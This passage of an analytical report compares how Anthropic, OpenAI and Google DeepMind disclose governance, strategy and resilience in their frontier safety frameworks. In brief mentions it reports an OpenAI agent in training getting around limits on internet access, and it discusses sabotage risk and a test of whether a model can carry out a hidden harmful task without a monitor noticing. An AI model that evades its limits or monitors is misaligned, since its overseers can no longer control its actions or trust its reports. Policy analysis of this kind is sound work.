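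OpenAI may be preparing a more precise text. Constantin reported in August that outside organisations would help OpenAI revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that it was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue.

It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The Frontier Governance Framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but OpenAI published the framework two months before the reported break-up.

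### Google DeepMind does not name its decision-makers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has a one-paragraph governance section, in which the company calls its internal governance structure "well-established and comprehensive". The company says it has allocated responsibilities at every level of the organisation, and that legal, compliance and safety reviews include procedures for escalating problems.

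Once a model reaches one of the capability levels in Google's framework, Google can release it only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. For some risks, the rule also covers high-risk uses inside the company. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, the function must also consider a safety case. The function can allow a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without the usual capability assessment.

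The function has power over releases, but a reader can't tell whether it is a committee of executives, a panel of safety specialists or one manager. The framework is equally vague about the "corporate governance bodies" that review updates to it. These may or may not include the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team called the new section thin and could not tell from it who can stop a release, who makes the other decisions, or how Google handles escalation and disputes between its teams. These complaints are fair. SaferAI had already given an earlier version of the framework only 12 percent for governance, and the new section does little to address SaferAI's concerns.

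The critic thought version 3.1 was an improvement overall, and the complaint is about disclosure. Google may well have detailed internal rules, since large companies often do and the paragraph reads like a summary of some, but outsiders can't verify that.

As a listed company, Alphabet also describes its board and committees in shareholder filings. Like Anthropic's S-1, those filings are not among the safety documents scored here, so they could not raise the score even if they covered AI risk in detail. The Gemini 4 Argon safety report and model card are among them, and a passage in either that identified the governance function would count toward the score.

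### Rules for choosing outside reviewers

Outside review can partly make up for decisions that stay within management, provided the company doesn't pick reviewers because they are likely to agree with it. Anthropic has the most detailed rules for choosing reviewers. They must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a team whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify.

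The conflict-of-interest policy bars the reviewing organisation from having any financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation, who also may not have a family member, partner or housemate working at the company.

Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must also consult the board. The Trust can request a public or private review of any Risk Report, or of part of one. This was an important addition, because otherwise a full review is compulsory only if two conditions hold:

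- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge the conclusions.

GovAI had criticised these conditions as narrow before the Trust gained its new power.

The timing weakens the review somewhat. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, then have 30 days to comment. The CEO and the RSO have normally approved the report by then, so the reviewers can criticise their decision but not inform it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust conduct theirs.

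Anthropic also promises that reviewers can publish what they like, apart from confidential information. METR's review of part of the August Risk Report seems to have followed different terms, because Anthropic could veto it.

Under both of its frameworks, OpenAI can bring in outside testers or experts when it considers this appropriate, but neither framework contains rules about their independence. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company similarly consults external experts "as needed".

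In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo published the terms of its agreement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

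The rule on conversations with OpenAI staff is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Critics had expected more because in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

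OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This answers part of the complaint, but assessors who need permission to speak to someone are less likely to come across a problem that OpenAI hasn't noticed.

### How staff can report breaches

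Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. The recipients they can choose from include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic says that an update to its reporting policy, which it released internally in February 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

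Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reported breaches, including those the company could not substantiate. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, but can choose whether to tell the public. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

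Staff also need enough information to recognise a breach. Since July, Anthropic has promised to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. It previously promised this to everyone with regular clearance, who now receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says it made the change because some details are sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer looks only at procedure, so the company would pass even if the CEO and the RSO had followed the correct steps to approve a badly mistaken Risk Report.

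OpenAI employees can raise concerns about the Preparedness Framework through the company's general policy for such complaints. OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible breaches and to take corrective action when it confirms one. The framework contains no promise to tell the board. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information.

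Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year. It assesses its own compliance during each review and reports the result to unnamed corporate governance bodies.

### What the boards have done

Nearly everything described so far in this section is a promise. The TCFD's guidance on Governance (a) suggested that companies describe how their boards learn about climate risk and how often. Anthropic comes closest, with quarterly updates and a Risk Report two to four times a year. OpenAI doesn't say how often its board committee receives reports. Google DeepMind reviews its framework yearly but sets no schedule for telling directors about individual models.

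None of the three frameworks records a board meeting, a paper given to directors, or a decision in which the board overruled management. This is unsurprising, since such records would belong in a document that reviews a past period, not in a policy. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best candidate. The company's policy requires each report to explain how it made any decisions since the previous report to start using certain powerful models internally.

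In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For instance, some tests had finished three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The list is too old to count towards a score, but it is specific enough to be a good model for a published summary of the annual compliance review.

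In the November post, OpenAI says it paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It presents these as company decisions and doesn't attribute them to an officer or a committee. Because the passage doesn't show who had the authority to make them, they belong under risk management rather than governance.

More information about OpenAI's board would also help readers judge a current dispute. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused it of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. These are allegations, but it would be useful to know when the directors heard about the incidents and what they did.

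### The Governance scores

These scores are based on the standing policies, Anthropic's log of changes and OpenAI's public posts. They are provisional minimums, since a better passage in a system card or Risk Report would raise them.

| Developer | Governance (a), the board | Governance (b), management |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **2.** The policy sets out when the board and the Trust receive information and when they must approve a report. It doesn't record what they did. | **2.** The policy names the CEO and the RSO as decision-makers and lists the RSO's duties. It doesn't report how they reached a particular decision. |
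| OpenAI | **2.** The framework names the board committee and gives the board power to reverse decisions. It doesn't record any use of that power. | **2.** The framework separates the advisory group's role from the leadership's. OpenAI reports pauses without identifying who ordered them. |
| Google DeepMind | **1.** Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. | **1.** An unnamed "governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. |

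Anthropic discloses much more than OpenAI about when management reports to the board, but the two companies receive the same scores because a four-point scale is too coarse to show the difference. None of the passages used to set these scores covers what the risks could cost the company, so the financial note beside each score is blank.

Anthropic's score of 2 is one of two decisions that a second coder might reasonably dispute. Anthropic did act within the twelve-month period, by changing its system for reporting breaches in February 2026. It still gets a 2 because a new rule is a promise about future conduct. If new rules counted as actions, any company could earn a 3 by editing its policy.

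The other is Google DeepMind's 1 for management. A disclosure gets a 2 if it is specific about "who, what or how", and the framework is fairly specific about how a release gets approval, so a coder who applied the wording literally would give it a 2. It gets a 1 here because Governance (b) is mainly about who decides, and Google DeepMind leaves that out.

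## What the documents say about business strategy

When a company's leaders stop a release for safety reasons, the effect on its business plan belongs under Strategy (b). Strategy (a) covers the risks a company sees over the short, medium and long term.

The TCFD let each company decide how many years counted as short, medium or long term, taking into account how long its assets would last. Under Strategy (b), it suggested that companies cover products, research spending, operating costs, revenue and access to capital, among other things.

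### Most risks come without dates

The three developers sort risks mainly by type and by how capable a model would have to be to pose them. They sometimes indicate the order in which the risks might arise, but they rarely estimate when.

Anthropic came closest to giving time horizons in its February 2026 Risk Report. It rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 was still far from able to do all the work. But it thought most or all of the work in key fields might become automatable "in the next few years", and considered this the threat most likely to transform the world. It expected the danger of sabotage by AI models to lie mostly inside AI companies in the near term, and possibly in governments later.

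The February report also has a "Looking forward" section for each of its four risks. Three of these are brief statements of intent, such as developing better tests or watching for new jailbreaks. The fourth, on sabotage, is much longer and explains when the report's own argument would stop applying. Anthropic lists 13 claims that the argument relies on, with examples of what would cast doubt on each. They include:

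- a new model scoring above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing
- a model working in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does
- a single release that improves on the last one as much as a fivefold increase in computing power would

These are good warning signs, and probably more useful than a vague forecast. But Anthropic didn't estimate when any of them might appear, and the last may have appeared within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April, and thezvi (2026) considers it several release cycles ahead of Opus 4.6 in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic published a separate risk assessment for Mythos Preview, as its own conditions implied it should.

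The August Risk Report seems to look ahead even less. According to thezvi, its misalignment assessment covers only models that existed by 15 July, including the internal Model 2. He would have liked Anthropic to project the risk from future models, but understood why a 186-page report might leave this out.

The August report gives one estimate with a time period. Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new kind of biological or chemical weapon at no more than about 1 in 50 per decade, an estimate thezvi thinks is too low. Even if the figure is right, it is an average rate, so readers can't tell from it whether most of the danger falls in the first year or the tenth. That matters a great deal if models are improving quickly.

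OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates "tracked" categories of risk, which already have thresholds, from "research" categories, which OpenAI is still studying. This roughly separates present from future concerns, but a research category could become urgent within a month or not at all. Google DeepMind has used alert thresholds in its framework as a kind of very short time horizon, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

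Sorting by capability is reasonable, because nobody knows when a model will reach a given threshold and a wrong date could make people complacent. But governments and businesses need some idea of timing to plan, and the TCFD asked only for broad periods. A developer could say that it expects a threshold to matter within two years, between two and five, or later, and revise the estimate in each report.

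Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out what the company hopes to achieve, so it belongs under metrics and targets. GovAI describes the Roadmap as covering the coming months and years, but it doesn't show when Anthropic expects each risk to arise.

### The risk of speeding up everyone else

One risk in Anthropic's reports comes directly from its business strategy. In a section titled "Acceleration dynamics", Anthropic acknowledged in February that by building powerful models it may help other developers build them sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. It described three ways this could happen:

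- Competitors can train their own models on the output of Anthropic's, a practice known as distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent.
- They can learn from leaks, or work out Anthropic's methods by studying its models.
- Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

Anthropic did not decide whether accelerating AI progress is harmful overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to regulate, but it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It may also mean that powerful AI arrives while computing hardware is still fairly scarce, which would limit how suddenly progress could speed up. Anthropic called acceleration a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that the risks were low.

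That is a serious admission for Anthropic to make about its own business model, and neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's has an equivalent section. But Anthropic presents it only as a caveat. It doesn't say how much acceleration would change its plans, or whether it has ever delayed a product or turned down an investment for this reason.

In August, Anthropic added that other developers also use Claude in their own AI work, as thezvi notes. He thinks Anthropic left out another effect, that competitors push harder when they are behind, and believes this has had a large impact on OpenAI.

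Distillation is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, since a competitor that copies a model can undercut the company that paid to develop it. Anthropic discusses only the safety side. It also treats its own use of AI mainly as a safety matter. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast. An investor would want to know the financial value of that speedup, but in a Risk Report it serves as evidence of how close the company is to a capability threshold.

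### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Both Risk Reports have a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company. In February, Anthropic gave three:

- It can put extra effort into valuable uses of AI, such as life sciences, education and healthcare.
- It can develop safety practices that work in a competitive business, which other companies and regulators might then adopt.
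- It can inform the public and policymakers about what the most capable models do, with more credibility than an outsider would have.

Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75 percent on some plans, and says that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connectors to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. In August, according to thezvi, it also cited its cautious handling of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its support for some safety laws.

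Anthropic makes a strategy disclosure when it explains that its plan for reducing risk depends on being a successful company with some of the world's best models. If it fell behind, it would lose its opportunity to test safety practices on frontier models and much of its influence over other developers. This dependence matters to the public and should also interest investors, because it gives the company a safety argument for competing hard.

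But Anthropic spends most of the section arguing that its existing plans are worth the risk, whereas a strategy disclosure explains how a risk has changed a company's plans. It concludes that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", but it doesn't total the benefits or the harms, or say what result would fail the test. It also says it does not want to preserve its position "at all costs", but doesn't say when it would give that position up.

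thezvi makes the obvious objection that Anthropic can't be objective about whether Anthropic should continue. He sees some merit in its claims all the same. Anthropic itself said in February that the section might have to carry more weight if risks rose. By August it had raised its misalignment rating, so the argument ought to have become more demanding, with something like a list of the conditions under which staying at the frontier would no longer be worthwhile.

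### When safety findings changed the business plan

The events of 2026 are a better test of Strategy (b), because safety concerns repeatedly altered what the companies trained and released.

| Decision | Where the company disclosed it | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release, April | System card | The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws |
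| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks, August | An announcement, then *Path to Astra* | The Hugging Face breach in July |
| OpenAI pauses most other work with tool-using versions of its most capable models, September | An incident report | An agent in training got around limits on internet access |
| OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its November post on frontier risk | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |

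Anthropic's decision not to release one of its models to the public is the best documented. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that the company still published a 244-page system card for the model. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The public first learned from the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, about seven weeks before OpenAI explained the decision in its November post. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a safety finding serious enough to stop a release may also keep the system card from being published.

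Anthropic disclosed the unreleased Model 2 in its August Risk Report and said that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, as Axios reported. It is less clear whether safety was a reason for not releasing the model. thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised for general use, too dangerous, or too likely to accelerate competitors.

None of these disclosures, as described here, gives a commercial effect, which is the information a finance director would need first. OpenAI said how long its August pause lasted, but not what it cost or which products it delayed. Anthropic did not estimate the sales it lost by restricting Mythos Preview.

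A rough calculation shows what is missing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May. Suppose that a tenth of this came from one model and that the company had to withdraw it for three months:

$47 billion × 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ $1.2 billion

The true loss would be smaller if customers switched to an older Claude model, and larger if they left for a competitor and didn't come back. The $47 billion is the only real figure in this example. To replace the others with real figures, readers would need to know how much revenue depends on models near a capability threshold and how long a typical delay would last.

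The costs Anthropic discusses in its Risk Reports are costs to society. In February it cited estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic had cost the United States about $16 trillion. It also warned that extending its filters to every use that might help someone design a new biological weapon could hold back valuable medical research. That trade-off is a good explanation of why the company had not extended the filters. Anthropic gave no figure for what its existing filters, monitoring and security cost to run.

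Some of these figures may appear in unpublished versions of the documents. Anthropic says it redacts commercially sensitive material from its risk reports when the public benefit of publishing it would be too small to justify doing so. Competitors would want to know which model earns the most, but a company could still publish a range or say whether a delay had been large enough to affect its plans for the year.

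### What investors learn

Investors have a stronger claim to this information than readers of a system card do. Alphabet has to describe the main risks to its business in its annual report, and for several years it has warned that problems with its AI products could lead to lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. These warnings apply the financial definition of materiality, which is missing from Google's safety reports. But they are too general to be much use for estimating how revenue would change if a Gemini model reached a Critical Capability Level and Google had to delay it.

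Anthropic's S-1 could eventually contain more about business strategy. The company confidentially submitted a draft on 1 June, and NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* quotes it as saying this gave it "the option to go public" after the regulator's review. Only the regulator sees a confidential draft at first, and AllMind had found no public version as of 6 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar filing either.

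Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look in the S-1 for safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. It also advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. This almost exactly matches Strategy (b) on the financial reading. Morningstar's analyst lists several ways in which safety problems could affect Anthropic's finances, including legal liability, security costs and lost trust among business customers.

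A prospectus also differs from a safety report in its legal consequences. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk has done Anthropic little harm and has even helped its brand, whereas the risks listed in a prospectus are statements to investors for which the company can be liable. This should make Anthropic more careful, but not necessarily more informative. Lawyers often respond to liability by listing every conceivable danger in general language, so that no shareholder can later complain that they weren't warned. A long list of risks without amounts would add little to what Anthropic already publishes.

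### The Strategy scores

These scores are again provisional minimums.

| Developer | Strategy (a), risks over time | Strategy (b), effects on the business |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **2.** It names its main risks and gives rough periods for two of them. It does not sort them all by time. | **3.** It withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and explained why. |
| OpenAI | **1.** It separates tracked risks from those it is still researching, but gives no periods. | **3.** It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 and gave a reason. |
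| Google DeepMind | **1.** It names its main risks and uses alert thresholds, but gives no longer periods. | **1.** It describes wider access to Gemini 4 Argon for trusted users, but not how risk has changed its plans. |

Anthropic gets a 2 for Strategy (a) because readers can tell which risk it expects to grow and roughly how soon. A second coder could reasonably give it a 1, since its time frame, "the next few years", is imprecise.

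OpenAI's figure of 3 depends on splitting one sentence in its November post between two pillars. The pause in training goes under risk management because OpenAI stopped work to control a danger. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits risk management and Strategy (b) about equally well, so it goes under strategy by the last-resort rule.

The financial notes are blank for all six scores. Under the financial reading, the two 3s for Strategy (b) would fall to 1 at most, because an investor would learn that a product was late or restricted but not how that affected the company.

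## What the documents say about resilience under different futures

The pauses and withheld models of 2026 show how developers reacted to events. Under Strategy (c), the TCFD asked companies to test their plans in advance and describe how resilient their strategies would be under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less.

Suppose an oil company plans to develop a field that will take 25 years to pay for itself. If governments hold warming to 2°C, demand for oil might collapse in year 15, and investors would want to know what the company would do then. The TCFD's guidance suggested that companies describe where their strategy could be affected, how it might change, and which scenarios and time periods they had considered. It also stressed that scenarios are not forecasts, so a company can use a future it thinks unlikely, provided that future is plausible and would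 strain the plan. Even for climate change, few companies disclosed the resilience of their strategies well.

### Threat scenarios leave the company's plan untested

AI developers write many scenarios, most of them threat scenarios, which describe how a model could cause harm. In a typical one, someone with basic scientific training gets past a model's safeguards and uses its help to make a known biological weapon. Developers need such scenarios to decide what to test. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so.

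In a strategy scenario, the company's own circumstances change. A threat scenario about model theft might describe a foreign intelligence service copying the model, removing its safeguards and using it in attacks. In a strategy scenario, such thefts might become common a year before the developer expected to be able to prevent them. The developer would then have to decide whether to keep training stronger models, and work out what a delay would cost.

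The coder therefore puts threat scenarios under Risk management (a). A passage counts towards Strategy (c) only if it covers both a change in the company's circumstances and how well the company's plan would work afterwards.

Anthropic lists 13 claims that its sabotage argument relies on, but the list narrowly misses this standard. So does OpenAI's promise, in its Frontier Governance Framework, to record its reasons for accepting a model's risks, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Recording these conditions is a good habit, but they only cover when an argument about a model would fail. To meet the standard, OpenAI would still have to explain what it would do next. The passage also doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing these records.

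### Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors

The nearest thing to a set of strategy scenarios is Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which pairs three competitive situations with commitments.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | Commitment | Would it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
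| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that risk is contained | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall reduction in risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to meet or exceed that standard | Not necessarily |

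Both commitments to delay apply only once a model is highly capable, meaning that it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research for some time before either commitment took effect.

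The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would not be in the lead, and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures, so only general upleveling could apply, with no duty to delay. Yet this is the future that worries Anthropic most in the policy's introduction, where it writes that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

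Anthropic promises that in such a race it would keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. Since April it has also said that it would strongly consider a pause even in situations the appendix leaves out, though this falls well short of a plan for one.

The delay in the lead situation is also limited. Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead, but suppose it means anything over three months and Anthropic is nine months ahead. If Anthropic stops development and its competitors continue, the commitment ends after six months, whether or not the safety problem is solved. Anthropic would also have a financial incentive to conclude that its lead was small.

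Several other things are missing:

- **Likelihoods.** Anthropic doesn't indicate which situation it thinks it is in or which it expects. The TCFD didn't require probabilities, but a rough ranking would help readers.
- **Trigger evidence.** Readers can't tell what would count as "clear" or "strong" evidence about a competitor's unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement.
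- **Effects on the company.** There is no estimate of how long a delay could last before it threatened Anthropic's revenue or its safety research.
- **Other kinds of change.** All three situations concern competitors. None covers a new law, a shortage of money or a failure of Anthropic's own tests.

### OpenAI can adjust its safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers one situation of this kind. Another developer might release a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change the level of safeguards it requires in that area of risk, on three conditions:

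- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This wording was still in force in early December 2026, pending OpenAI's rewrite. The conditions are fairly strict, and public acknowledgement would let outsiders see whether OpenAI had used the clause.

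However, competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions when the three conditions aren't met. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight the baseline carries, so a reader couldn't tell whether a competitor's carelessness had changed the decision.

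In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the text again before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had done so. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards for Astra, but a scenario in which capabilities advanced faster than OpenAI updated its framework would have been worth working through in 2025.

### Google DeepMind's measures work best if everyone adopts them

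When Google DeepMind decides whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other companies' publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It doesn't promise to announce when this affects a decision, or to stay more protective than the competitor.

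The developer can also judge its security against theft to be adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. This test relies on current industry practice, which may be too weak across all developers.

At the start of its framework, Google DeepMind says that some safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is a brief statement about resilience, because the company identifies a future in which part of its plan would largely fail. It doesn't say which safeguards it means or what it would do if other developers refused to adopt them.

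The framework also allows for faster progress. Google DeepMind may test models more often or adjust its alert thresholds if its safety buffer, the gap between a warning and the dangerous capability itself, no longer seems adequate. That is a sensible response, but a reader can't tell how fast progress would have to be to prompt these changes, or whether the company could build the necessary safeguards in the time left.

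### The marginal risk argument

All three developers' policies leave room for a marginal risk argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Other developers' models can already help someone cause a certain kind of harm, and their safeguards are no better than ours.
2. Anyone who wanted to cause that harm could use one of those models instead.
3. Withholding our model, or protecting it more heavily, would therefore prevent little harm.
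4. Doing so would be costly, both to the company and to people who would benefit from the model.

The conclusion is that the company may go ahead. The second premise is plausible for misuse, since a criminal whom one chatbot turns away can try another. It is much less plausible for misalignment. If a developer's own model might sabotage its research, a careless competitor adds a separate danger rather than another route to the same harm. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it mentions other companies' models when weighing misuse but not the risks of automated AI research. OpenAI's clause on adjusting safeguards, however, covers all its tracked categories, including AI that improves itself.

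The argument can also be correct for each developer and still lead to a bad result for all of them together. Suppose an attacker tries each developer's model in turn until one helps, and each model independently has a 50 percent chance of helping. With n developers, the chance that at least one model helps is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which rises as n grows. The 50 percent figure is invented, and real models probably share many weaknesses, so their chances of helping are probably not independent.

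| Situation | Chance that the attacker gets help |
|---|---|
| Four developers, each with a 50% chance of helping | 93.8% |
| A fifth developer joins, also at 50% | 96.9% |
| One of the five improves its safeguards, to 10% | 94.4% |
| All five improve their safeguards, to 10% | 41.0% |

Each of the five developers can truthfully claim to add only 3 percentage points of risk, given that the other four exist. But together they have raised the attacker's chances from zero to 97 percent, and no company's marginal risk analysis would show that.

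This is why critics worry that developers' standards will fall together. If one developer weakens its safeguards because a competitor's are weak, the next developer has a lower standard to compare itself with. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would keep it from dropping to the competitor's level, but the least careful company still largely determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

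According to GovAI, if Anthropic had kept its old promise to pause and then relied on the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to understate its marginal risk.

That exception had already grown. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since version 3.0, the stronger measures have been recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to adopt them alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on version 3.0, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded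 that readers could easily have thought it more binding.

The developers reply that this is a collective action problem, in which each company can achieve little alone and everyone would do better by acting together. The table supports this, since one developer's improvement lowers the attacker's chances by less than 3 percentage points, while the same improvement by all five lowers them by 56. Anthropic adds that a developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research while others carried on.

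OpenAI has similarly argued for common rules, writing that international standards could help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for the proposal.

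The reply explains well why one careful company can't make the industry safe, but it doesn't show that any particular release is safe. It also implies that developers should work hard to get common rules. GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less on regulation than its own reasoning called for. Two provisions in Anthropic's policy help. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is limited. And if it relies partly on marginal risk when the risk across the industry is high, it must compare itself with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to press for regulation. Neither of the other two frameworks requires as much.

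### A resilience disclosure for an invented developer

Partnership on AI's draft has no item on resilience, so it doesn't offer a model for a better disclosure. Partnership on AI does suggest that companies consider how durable their competitive advantages are "given the pace of change". It also lists resiliency among the qualities of AI systems that companies should pay attention to, but a resilient system doesn't guarantee that the company's plan is resilient.

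The following example is for an invented developer, Larkfield. Apart from one percentage taken from OpenAI, all the figures are illustrative. Larkfield's plan rests on these assumptions:

- Its models' cyber capabilities double every six months, and two more doublings will take them to its threshold for dangerous capability, in 12 months.
- The safeguards it needs at that threshold will be ready in 10 months.
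- Its next model will cost $500 million to train and add $200 million a month to revenue.
- It spends $400 million a year on safety work, paid for from revenue.

| Future | Assumption | What fails first | Response | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | Capabilities double every three months | The schedule for building safeguards | Withhold the model until the safeguards are ready, and monitor training more closely | $900 million |
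| A failed test | The main cyber test no longer separates models below the threshold from those above it | The release rule, which depends on that test | Treat the model as above the threshold, and admit only vetted customers for three months while experts build a new test | $330 million |
| A halted release | A regulator blocks the model for six months after an accident at another company | The funding for safety work | Protect the safety budget, postpone the next training run and use cash reserves | $1.2 billion |

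With faster progress, the model reaches the threshold in six months, but the safeguards still take ten. Withholding the model for the four months in between costs $800 million (4 × $200 million) compared with releasing it as soon as it is ready. The other $100 million is for monitoring during training. It is 20 percent of $500 million, based on Constantin's report that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent more computing power. This response has precedents. In August OpenAI kept many research tasks involving Astra on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

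The failed test costs less because Larkfield can still sell to some customers. If it loses half of the expected $200 million a month in new revenue for three months, it loses $300 million. The new test and the expert trials cost another $30 million. OpenAI says it has already treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, so Larkfield would not be the first to take this precaution.

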